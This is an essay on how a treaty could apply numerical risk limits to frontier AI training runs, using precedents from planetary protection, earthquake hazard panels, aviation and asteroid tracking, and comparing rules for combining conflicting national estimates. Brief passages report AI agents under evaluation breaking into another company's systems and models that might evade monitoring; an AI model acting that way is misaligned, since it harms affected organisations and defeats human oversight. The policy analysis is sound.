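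They also suggested that COSPAR's members may never have meant the limit as a true probability and only wanted the formula's output to stay below a certain number. In that case the output was one of many possible indices of danger, and it mattered only because countries had agreed to use it. A treaty on AI could adopt an index in the same way, without requiring State A or State B to believe it was a true probability. But the states would have to fix the inputs as well as the formula, and they would come under pressure to change the inputs whenever new evidence arrived, as NASA did with the chance of growth.

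### From probabilities to categories

After the 1978 report, NASA looked for a simpler system. *A proposed new policy for planetary protection* found the existing rules excessive for missions such as Voyager and ambiguous for Pioneer Venus. In 1984, COSPAR accepted NASA's alternative, which sorts missions into five categories by destination and type. A mission to Mercury needs no precautions, a Mars orbiter needs some, and a Mars lander needs more. The fifth category covers missions that return to Earth.

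Under the rules in force in 2006, COSPAR no longer asked each mission to estimate the chance of growth, but it still limited the number of spores, which technicians can count, and the chance of impact, which navigators can calculate. A Mars lander without instruments for detecting life could carry up to 300,000 spores on its surface, the level Viking had reached before heating. An orbiter had to have at most a 1 percent chance of hitting Mars within 20 years and at most a 5 percent chance within 50, unless engineers had cleaned it to a set standard.

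The National Research Council pointed out that anyone who limits both the spores on a lander and the acceptable chance of contamination is still implicitly assuming a chance that the microbes will grow. A limit on an AI capability similarly assumes something about how often people would misuse it. The spore count is also rough, because technicians heat a sample and see what grows in a dish within three days, and ordinary laboratory culture can miss up to 99 percent of the microbes in a community.

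The National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report* describes how another committee repeated the old calculation in 1992. With the 1978 value for the chance of growth, the calculation allowed nearly 100 billion microbes on a lander, or about 100,000 per square centimetre. The committee called attempts to estimate the chance of growth "purely subjective" without better data and recommended abandoning the calculation. It still wanted landers to be at least as clean as the Viking landers were before they were heated, mainly because living or dead cells from Earth could mislead instruments that later searched for life. Scientists could accept that reason even if they disagreed about growth on Mars.

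### Europa and the danger of multiplying

The calculation was used again for the icy moons of the outer planets. In 2000 a National Research Council committee recommended that each mission to Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice, should have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of contaminating that ocean with even one living microbe. It took the figure from COSPAR's 1964 limit for consistency. In an example calculation, the committee divided microbes into four classes, multiplied seven factors for each class and arrived at a probability of 3.8 in 100,000, which was within the limit.

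The 2012 committee rejected this method. It thought scientists could estimate only one of the seven factors with any confidence, the chance of landing where the surface connects with the ocean. Estimates of the others could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Several of the factors also overlapped. The example counted the microbes that radiation and vacuum would kill on the way to Jupiter, then counted deaths from radiation near Europa as if they were unrelated.

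Multiplying overlapping factors as if they were independent gives the wrong answer here, much as it does for two reactor pumps that can fail together. The microbes that survive the journey are the toughest, so the radiation near Europa may kill few of them. Assuming independence therefore makes the danger look too small, whereas Harrison and North had found that it made the danger look too great. Because the error can go in either direction, an approving body could not correct for it by adding a standard safety margin.

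The National Academies committee advised against multiplying such factors unless data "unequivocally define" the value, variation and independence of every one. It instead proposed seven yes-or-no questions, including whether the destination lacks liquid water, an element that life needs, or a source of chemical energy. If current data support a yes to any of the first six, the mission needs only routine cleaning. If only the seventh answer is yes, heating at 60°C for five hours would be enough. If every answer is no, engineers must heat the whole spacecraft above 110°C for 30 hours, and if it can't withstand that, the space agency may have to cancel the mission.

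One of the questions still involves a probability: whether the craft has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of reaching a habitable environment within a thousand years. The committee thought that chance could be estimated from geology and the landing site. The other questions need judgment too, since scientists have to agree on what "current data" show. But because the answers aren't combined into a product of seven numbers, a mistake in one isn't concealed, and anyone who disputes the decision can say which answer they think is wrong.

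### Two studies of the same earthquakes

Earthquake experts kept using probabilities but changed how they produced them. Seismic hazard analysis estimates the probability that the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level in a year. Scientists have some data for this, but large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that even their causes are poorly understood.

Two studies of earthquake hazard published in 1989 covered most of the same nuclear plants. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, questioned experts individually about where earthquakes start and how shaking spreads, then combined their answers for 69 sites. The power industry's Electric Power Research Institute organised its geoscientists into teams to study where earthquakes start, while its own analysts chose and weighted the models of how shaking spreads.

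*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' mean hazards differed significantly for most sites, while their medians were much closer. The gap between the means affected policy, and several attempts to explain it were inadequate. Livermore's means were generally higher, so a sceptic could suspect that each study's sponsor had got the answer it preferred.

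A more ordinary explanation is that one high estimate can dominate a mean, as State B's would. If four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at one in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at one in a thousand, the median is one in 100,000 but the mean is about one in 4,800. In the Livermore study, one of the five experts on how shaking spreads dominated the mean in this way at many sites. The sponsors of the 1997 report warned that giving every expert strictly equal weight can let a single outlier drive the final result.

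Dropping the outlier is not an obvious remedy, because the fifth expert may be the only one who has noticed a real danger. An analyst who can remove inconvenient experts can also produce almost any mean. Someone has to find out why that expert disagrees and whether other specialists find the reasons credible.

### The 1997 procedure

The regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993. Some of those involved wanted it to decide which study was correct. Its seven members concluded that the studies differed mainly because of how people had gathered and combined the judgments, so they declined to choose one and designed a procedure for future studies. Budnitz and colleagues hoped that results from the procedure would stay stable for five to ten years, or until significant new evidence appeared.

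They wanted a study to represent the full range of interpretations that informed specialists could defend and to show how much credibility each deserves, because they did not expect experts to agree and did not think any one interpretation of a complex question could be singled out as correct. The result is a spread of weighted hazard estimates. Ideally, all the experts can endorse the spread as a fair picture of what their field knows, even if they don't accept one another's views.

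The procedure has four levels, each more expensive and with more expert involvement than the last. At the first level, one analyst or a small team evaluates the published work. At the second, they also contact the scientists behind competing models, and at the third, they bring those scientists together to debate. The fourth, for the most disputed questions, adds a formal panel and a facilitator who runs its discussions and combines its judgments.

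Each member of that panel has to change roles. A scientist may start as the proponent of a theory, but must then act as an evaluator of every defensible view, including those of rivals. Finally, the member advises the facilitator on how to represent the whole field, including specialists who are not on the panel. This gives an expert with an unusual view a proper hearing. If the expert's evidence persuades others, the spread of estimates should widen to include that view. If it persuades nobody, the expert may still hold the view but should recognise that the field gives it little weight.

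The facilitator should not act as a "super-expert" with the final say. After enough discussion, giving the experts' views equal weight is usually adequate. If equal weights would misrepresent the field, the facilitator can assign unequal ones or describe the balance of opinion less rigidly. Independent reviewers follow the work from early on because they might not be able to tell from the final numbers that a discussion was badly run.

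The NRC's rules require an analysis of the uncertainty in earthquake estimates, and the agency published the 1997 procedure as guidance for meeting them. The procedure did not end disputes. Swiss nuclear plants later paid for a study at its fourth level, and the study gave higher hazard estimates than earlier work had. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, attacked the method in print in 2005, and Budnitz and others defended it. A careful procedure makes a result harder to dismiss, but a party that will have to pay because of the result still has a reason to dispute it.

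### Aircraft separation and asteroid 2024 YR4

Aviation authorities have an easier task, although they also regulate a very rare event. Through the International Civil Aviation Organization, states agreed to let aircraft at cruising altitude fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, beginning over the North Atlantic in 1997. Their target was at most five fatal accidents per billion flight-hours from the loss of vertical separation, a rate too low to test by counting collisions.

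They could measure what leads to a collision. Monitoring stations record how far aircraft stray from their assigned heights, and traffic data show how often aircraft pass above or below one another. A model developed in Britain in the 1960s combines these figures with the size and speed of the aircraft to estimate the risk of collision. The data have also revealed dangers that people might not have expected. For example, satellite navigation keeps aircraft so precisely on their routes that one straying from its height is more likely to hit another on the same route.

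Regional agencies repeat the calculation regularly. In some years the estimated risk has exceeded the target, often because crews flew at the wrong level after a misunderstanding with controllers. States can accept such a result because it comes from recorded flights, and they can reduce the risk by preventing the errors that caused it.

Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It was a single object on a single orbit, so it had no accident record. It was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. In late January 2025 the chance of impact passed 1 percent, the level at which an international warning network had agreed to notify governments.

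Separate centres in the United States and Europe calculated the odds. On 18 February NASA's figure peaked at 3.1 percent and the European Space Agency's at 2.8 percent. The centres used their own software but the same telescope observations and laws of gravity. Within a week, both figures had fallen to a few thousandths of a percent or less.

The centres' method was working correctly when the estimate rose and then collapsed. At first, the asteroid's possible positions on the impact date formed a band far wider than Earth. If Earth covers one hundredth of such a band, the chance of impact is roughly 1 percent. If more observations narrow the band to a third of its width and Earth is still inside, the chance triples. Once the band no longer includes Earth, the chance drops almost to zero. Anyone with a good enough telescope could help to settle the question almost eight years before the possible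 impact date.

### What AI has in common with these cases

The centres that tracked 2024 YR4 shared both their observations and a theory for turning them into a probability. Aviation authorities have flight records and a collision model, and seismologists have partial versions of both. Governments could share AI test results and records of computing use, but they have no accepted theory for calculating how likely a model with given test scores is to cause a catastrophe. The chance of growth on Mars was similar in this respect in 1964. The Mars estimates suggest that, without such a theory, experts can disagree by far more than a factor of a thousand, and the official figure can move almost as far in 15 years.

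The cases also differ in how much harm a wrong estimate could do. An engineer who is unsure about earthquakes can strengthen a reactor, and NASA could sterilise a lander with heat without knowing whether Mars was habitable. AI developers have no safeguard that is as independent of the unknown factor as heat is. They can restrict a model's internet access or monitor what it does, but whether those safeguards hold depends on how capable the model is and whether it tries to get around them. Those questions are part of what the assessors are trying to answer.

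The authority of the body in charge also matters. In the American earthquake dispute, a single regulator could require studies and decide how to act on them. COSPAR could only recommend limits, and it could not inspect a Soviet spacecraft. An approving body for AI would face governments much as COSPAR did, but with more money and military power at stake. It would have one advantage over COSPAR. Nobody could check Venus 3 for contamination after launch, but inspectors could visit a data centre if the treaty allowed it.

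COSPAR's history shows that rival countries can accept a numerical limit on a probability nobody can measure. The limit was fairly easy to accept because each country supplied its own estimates and no one could overrule them. A body that refused to approve an AI training run, however, would have to overrule somebody's estimate.

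## How conflicting estimates would be combined, and who would decide

Suppose five states each appoint a panel to estimate the probability that one training run will cause a catastrophe, and nobody can overrule a panel. State A's panel reports one in a million, State B's one in 10, State C's one in 100,000, State D's one in 10,000 and State E's one in 1,000. Their treaty allows the run only if the probability is below one in 1,000. To apply that limit, the approving body needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the five estimates into one.

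| Aggregation rule | All five panels | Decision | Without State B's panel | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 1 in 10,000 | Approve | 1 in 18,000 | Approve |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 6,300 | Approve | 1 in 32,000 | Approve |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 49 | Refuse | 1 in 3,600 | Approve |

The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is about 2 percent, or twenty times the limit. Nearly all of that comes from State B's estimate of one in ten, divided by five. The geometric mean averages the powers of ten instead. The estimates are 10 to the power of −6, −5, −4, −3 and −1, so the average power is −3.8 and the geometric mean is about 1.6 in 10,000, which is below the limit. A treaty that set the limit but not the rule for combining estimates would not settle whether this run could go ahead.

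### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean is appropriate if the body thinks one of the five panels is right, cannot tell which, and gives each the same chance. State B's panel, which puts the risk at one in ten, then has a one-in-five chance of being right, and that alone makes the overall probability at least 2 percent. To get below the limit while still counting State B's panel, the body would have to give that panel less than a 1 percent chance of being right.

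The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. State B's panel could report 99 percent and the median would stay at one in 10,000. This is sensible if an extreme estimate is probably a mistake, but dangerous if the one worried panel has noticed something the others missed.

The geometric mean gives every panel the same proportional influence. If any one of the five lowers its estimate tenfold, the result falls by a factor of about 1.6. Supporters of this rule give the example of an outsider who puts a risk at 10 percent and an insider with privileged information who puts it at one in 1,000. If the insider's estimate were one in 10,000 instead, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 5 percent despite the insider's extra confidence, while the geometric mean would fall from about 1 percent to a third of a percent.

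Many forecasters prefer to average odds instead of probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so one in ten becomes 1 to 9. For the five panels, the geometric mean is about 1.6 in 10,000 either way. But using odds would help a body that keeps receiving test results, because the geometric mean is then the same whether the body combines the estimates before or after updating them. Suppose the panels of A and B both accept that a result is ten times as likely if the run will end in catastrophe as if it will not. Each panel multiplies its odds by ten, and the geometric mean of their odds also rises tenfold. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, combining before the update gives 34 percent, and combining afterwards gives 26 percent.

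Another theoretical argument favors the geometric mean. A perfectly rational person who heard other people's probabilities would update on them as evidence. Baccelli and Stewart (2023) show in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that a geometric mean can match the result of such updating. If everyone started from the same beliefs and some standard assumptions hold, an arithmetic mean can match it only in trivial cases. States A and B almost certainly did not start from the same beliefs about AI, so the argument is weaker for them.

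The geometric mean of odds has also done well in practice. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al., 2014) compared ways of combining 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. It also beat them on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, though giving more weight to recent forecasts made a bigger difference than the choice of formula. The Metaculus comparison covered probabilities from 1 to 99 percent, so it is weak evidence about panels that report probabilities like one in a million.

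Critics of the geometric mean give the example of two surveyors who inspect a rented house. One puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50 percent, and the other at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in three million, which sounds safe, but no sensible guest would sleep there. Defenders answer that the second surveyor would have to know something decisive to justify such confidence. However, scientific experts often report tiny probabilities straight from a calculation, without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong. The geometric mean therefore gives these experts the most influence when they have been most careless.

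A card game shows that no formula for combining estimates can be right in every case. Three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says the third has a 50 percent chance of winning. A player with the king would have said zero, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. Any average of the two estimates would still be 50 percent, so to get the right answer, someone has to know what each player saw.

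The right rule for the five panels therefore depends on why they disagree. If each panel has different test results, the geometric mean is reasonable. If they have the same results but different theories of whether a capable model would escape control, at most one theory is right, and the arithmetic mean fits better. Most published disagreement about AI seems to be of the second kind, so for an irreversible harm the arithmetic mean is more defensible in principle, though it has a serious weakness once governments have a stake in the answer.

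### Estimates as bargaining moves

Under the arithmetic mean, any one of the five panels can block the run by reporting 0.5 percent. Even if the other four report zero, the average is then 0.1 percent, which is not below the limit. An estimate of 0.5 percent would not seem outlandish, because many researchers have published higher ones. A government that wanted to hold back a rival's company could use this veto in every case, and nobody could show that its panel was insincere. No panel can get the run approved on its own by reporting a low estimate. State A's panel, for example, could cut its estimate from one in a million to zero without noticeably changing the average.

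The geometric mean instead gives the advantage to panels that report low estimates. If one panel reports zero, the mean is zero and the body has to approve the run. A treaty could forbid reports of zero, but a panel could get the same result with a very small number. If four panels report one in ten and the fifth reports one in a trillion, the geometric mean is about 6 in 10,000, and the run goes ahead. The treaty could set a lowest permitted estimate, such as one in a million, but the states would then have to negotiate that number too. By contrast, State B's panel could not stop the run in the original example even by reporting that catastrophe was certain, since the geometric mean of the probabilities would still be only one in 4,000. If the body used the geometric mean of the odds, the panel would have to report 99.9 percent to stop the run.

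The median is harder to manipulate. State B's panel wants a refusal, but its estimate is already above the limit, so raising it further would not change the result. The panels of A, C and D could each change the decision by raising their estimates above the limit, but they have no reason to if their governments want the run approved.

The economist Hervé Moulin proved a general version of this in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). He assumed that participants choose a point on a line and have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. If the group chooses the median of the reported favourites, nobody can gain by misreporting theirs. Moulin also identified the other rules with this property that treat participants alike, use only their favourite points and never choose a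 result that everyone would want to move in the same direction. Each takes the median of the reports together with some fixed numbers that the designer chooses in advance.

With five panels there are four fixed numbers, and the result is the middle one when all nine numbers are ranked. If the fixed numbers are two zeros and two ones, the result is the ordinary median. With four ones it is the highest report, and with four zeros the lowest. A treaty could therefore be more cautious than the median without giving panels a reason to exaggerate. With three ones and one zero, for example, the result is the second-highest report, and the body would refuse this run because State E's panel is exactly at the limit.

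Moulin's theorem concerns the result each participant wants, which may differ from what the participant believes. If State A's government wants the run approved no matter what, its preferred result is zero whatever its scientists think, and the median gives it no reason to report anything else. Using the median limits what an insincere panel can achieve, but does not ensure that its members report what they believe.

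Preferences may not be single-peaked either. Suppose the official estimate also determines how strict the rules are for everyone else. State A's government might most want an estimate low enough for its company's run to go ahead. Its second choice might be an estimate so high that all frontier training stops. Its worst outcome could be an estimate slightly above the limit, which would stop its own company while smaller rivals catch up. A government with those preferences might gain by exaggerating.

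Coalitions could also manipulate the result, because three panels that report together control the median of five. If their governments care only about the estimate and have single-peaked preferences, they cannot all gain by misreporting, but governments care about many other things. Another government could offer State D a trade concession for raising its panel's estimate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, which would be enough to bring the median up to the limit.

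The choice of panels can matter as much as the choice of rule. If two allies of State B joined and also reported one in ten, the median of the seven panels would be one in 1,000, and the body would refuse the run. Under the arithmetic mean, adding 97 panels that each reported one in a million would dilute State B's estimate enough for the body to approve the run. A treaty among a few powers is unlikely to have that many panels, but a treaty with one panel for each of the UN's 193 members would.

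### The UN's scientific panel

The states could ask an arbiter for a single estimate instead of combining rival ones. The arbiter would need access to the companies' evidence, the competence to judge it, independence from the applicant and its government, and the trust of rival states. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

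An obvious candidate is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Two are American and two are Chinese. But under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's task is only to analyse existing research, in one annual report and in shorter briefs when it sees fit. The reports must not prescribe policy. The resolution does not authorise members to enter laboratories or test models. According to the UN's FAQ, the panel will not set rules or enforce standards.

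The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI. This would be a large loophole in an approval system, because a government could avoid the panel's review of a training run by calling it military. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms during a review in 2027.

The panel is fairly independent of governments. Its findings need no approval from the UN, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The panel is less clearly independent of industry, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The governments negotiating the resolution could not agree on detailed principles for the panel's work, so they adopted a vague text.

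In its first report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the institutions needed for independent assessment of AI risks as "embryonic". It adds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. This is also an argument against five national panels, because some would have to rely on experts from the country whose company was applying. The report expresses a broad consensus, and members need not endorse every point. State A could therefore accept such a report in general but dispute the one sentence on which a training run depended.

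The panel can work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and the panel released a brief on the incident on 21 September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) reports that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That position is scientifically sound, but it would not give an approving body a number to compare with a numerical criterion.

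### Approval by governments, as in climate science

States might find it harder to dismiss an estimate as foreign propaganda if their own officials had approved it. In the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence and the full reports.

Approval works by consensus, however, so each government can delay a sentence it dislikes. State A would object to a summary that put the risk of its company's run at one in ten, and State B would object to one in a million. They could probably both approve a sentence giving the whole range, but that would not settle whether the run was below the limit. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political, and that each cycle of IPCC reports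 takes six or seven years. A frontier model would be long out of date by then.

Rival states can also stop trusting a shared scientific body. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC, though American scientists had been central to its work for nearly four decades.

Governments have a smaller role in the *International AI Safety Report*. About 100 experts write it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. Representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advise them. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so it too makes no ruling. It could help earlier in the process by establishing which facts all the national panels should start from.

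### Government institutes and assessors inside companies

Government AI institutes can test models, which the UN panel cannot do. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched a network of these institutes in November 2024. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare methods and carry out joint tests, but the network has no power to approve or stop a training run.

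The institutes have skilled staff, and some have tested companies' models before release. Their weak point is independence, because each answers to a government that may want its own companies to win. China was not a founding member of their network, so a Chinese developer would see it as a group of rivals, and the American government would presumably see a Chinese-led network the same way. Joint testing could still narrow disputes. If American and Chinese institutes got the same result from the same test on the same model, any remaining dispute between their governments would be about what the result meant.

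Outside assessors who work inside the companies have the best access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

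The comparison with bank examiners is only partly fair. A bank cannot choose its examiner, and the examiner has a regulator's legal powers. The AI assessors have access only by agreement with the company. They are competent to find problems, and the right to publish gives them influence, but none of these arrangements lets them stop a training run. An assessor might also hesitate to report a high probability if its future access depended on the company's goodwill.

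Acceptance abroad would be harder still. None of the four organisations is Chinese. Beijing would have little reason to trust a judgment that American and British organisations had reached from evidence it could not see, and an American company would be very reluctant to give Chinese assessors free access to its offices. Jackson and colleagues call for transparent and tiered disclosure, in which different readers receive different amounts of detail. Under a treaty, resident assessors might see everything, other states' experts might see test results and methods, and the public might see a summary. The other states' experts could then check much of the reasoning without learning how to build the model.

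### A facilitated panel

A panel of experts modelled on the 1997 earthquake procedure could instead act as arbiter for a training run. Each state would nominate some of the experts, and all the states would have to accept the facilitator. State B's nominee would have to explain why the risk might be one in a million, and State A's nominee why it might be one in ten. They would then describe together how much support each view deserves.

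No panel of this kind exists for AI. Such a panel would probably be more competent than five national panels working separately, and it might be more acceptable because each state would have had a say in its membership. It would have no access of its own, so the resident assessors and government institutes would have to supply the evidence. It would also have to work faster than the most thorough earthquake studies. Those take years, during which the reactors stay in place, but an AI company would want an answer within months.

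Even a successful panel would produce a spread of estimates, and someone would have to turn that spread into a decision. Suppose the members gave equal credibility to each of the five national estimates, and this implied a 60 percent probability that the risk was below the limit of one in 1,000. The run would pass if the treaty required only that the risk be more likely than not to be below the limit, but it would fail if the treaty required 90 percent confidence. The states would then be arguing about how sure they need to be instead of how to average the estimates. That is an improvement, because the required degree of confidence is a value judgment, which governments can bargain over.

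### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States has objected even to the UN's advisory panel on AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, the American delegate Lauren Lovelace said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate" and that her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Those objections would apply far more strongly to a body that could refuse an American company permission to train a model.

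China voted for the UN panel, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Neither step required it to give up much. The panel cannot rule on anything, and support for an international forum is no evidence that Beijing would obey if foreign experts refused to approve a Chinese training run.

The two governments have been more willing to deal with each other directly. In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The leaders did not sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). Lim and Kok describe mistrust and competition as continuing obstacles (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system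 for AI safety*, 2026). As of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

An incident channel is much easier to agree on than an arbiter, because it carries facts about something that has already happened and neither side has to accept the other's estimate of what might happen next. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says the technology must develop under human control. A joint channel could slowly give their officials a common record of incidents, which would be some help to a later panel. So far, neither government has publicly offered to let outsiders decide whether its companies may train a model.

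### What happens when nobody agrees

Without a trusted arbiter, the treaty has to say what the approving body does when the panels fall on different sides of the limit. It could refuse every run unless all the panels are below the limit, or permit every run unless all of them are above it. For the five panels, the first default means refusal, because State E's panel is at the limit and State B's is a hundred times above it. The second means approval, because three panels are below. The same comparison at other limits gives these decisions:

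| Limit | Refuse unless all are below | Permit unless all are above | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 1 in 100 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 1 in 1,000 | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 1 in 100,000 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| 1 in 2 million | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

When estimates are this far apart, the default matters far more than the treaty's limit. Tightening the limit from one in 100 to one in 100,000 would not change the decision on this run under either default. Changing the default would reverse the decision at every limit from one in a million to one in ten.

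The defaults also determine whose estimate counts. Under the first, the highest estimate is always used, so any state can stop any run by appointing a pessimistic panel. Under the second, the lowest is used, so a state can get its own company's run approved by appointing an optimistic panel, and the treaty would restrain almost nobody.

One rule in Moulin's family has a built-in default. If all four fixed numbers equal the limit, the result is exactly one in 1,000 unless all five panels are on the same side of it. At that result, the body refuses the run if the treaty requires a probability "below one in 1,000", but allows it if the wording is "no higher than one in 1,000".

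Existing treaties contain both kinds of default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one member demands of another goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, an inspection needs 30 of the council's 51 votes. Trade law switched defaults in 1995. Before then, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. Members of the World Trade Organization now adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it, which never happens because the winner would have to agree.

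The reform made rulings almost automatic, but appointing judges to the organisation's appeals body still required consensus. The United States, unhappy with the judges' decisions, blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear cases. A government that disliked an AI treaty's default might disable the approving body in the same way, by refusing to agree on a facilitator or new panel members.

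If the harm is irreversible, refusing by default is safer, and it would also encourage the applicant to share evidence, because secrecy would no longer help it. But State A's government might leave a treaty under which State B could stop every run. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw on three months' notice, and an AI treaty would probably need a similar clause to attract the leading powers. After State A withdrew, its company could carry out the run without foreign scrutiny, and State B would be worse off than if the treaty had allowed the run by default with inspectors present.

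A milder default would let the company train models up to the largest size at which every panel put the risk below the limit. State B's panel might estimate the risk at one in ten for the full run but one in 5,000 for a version with a hundredth of the computing power. The company could train the smaller model, and the panels could examine it and revise their estimates for the next stage. This would work only if State B's panel were willing to name a size it considered safe enough, and if State A accepted that this size might be small.
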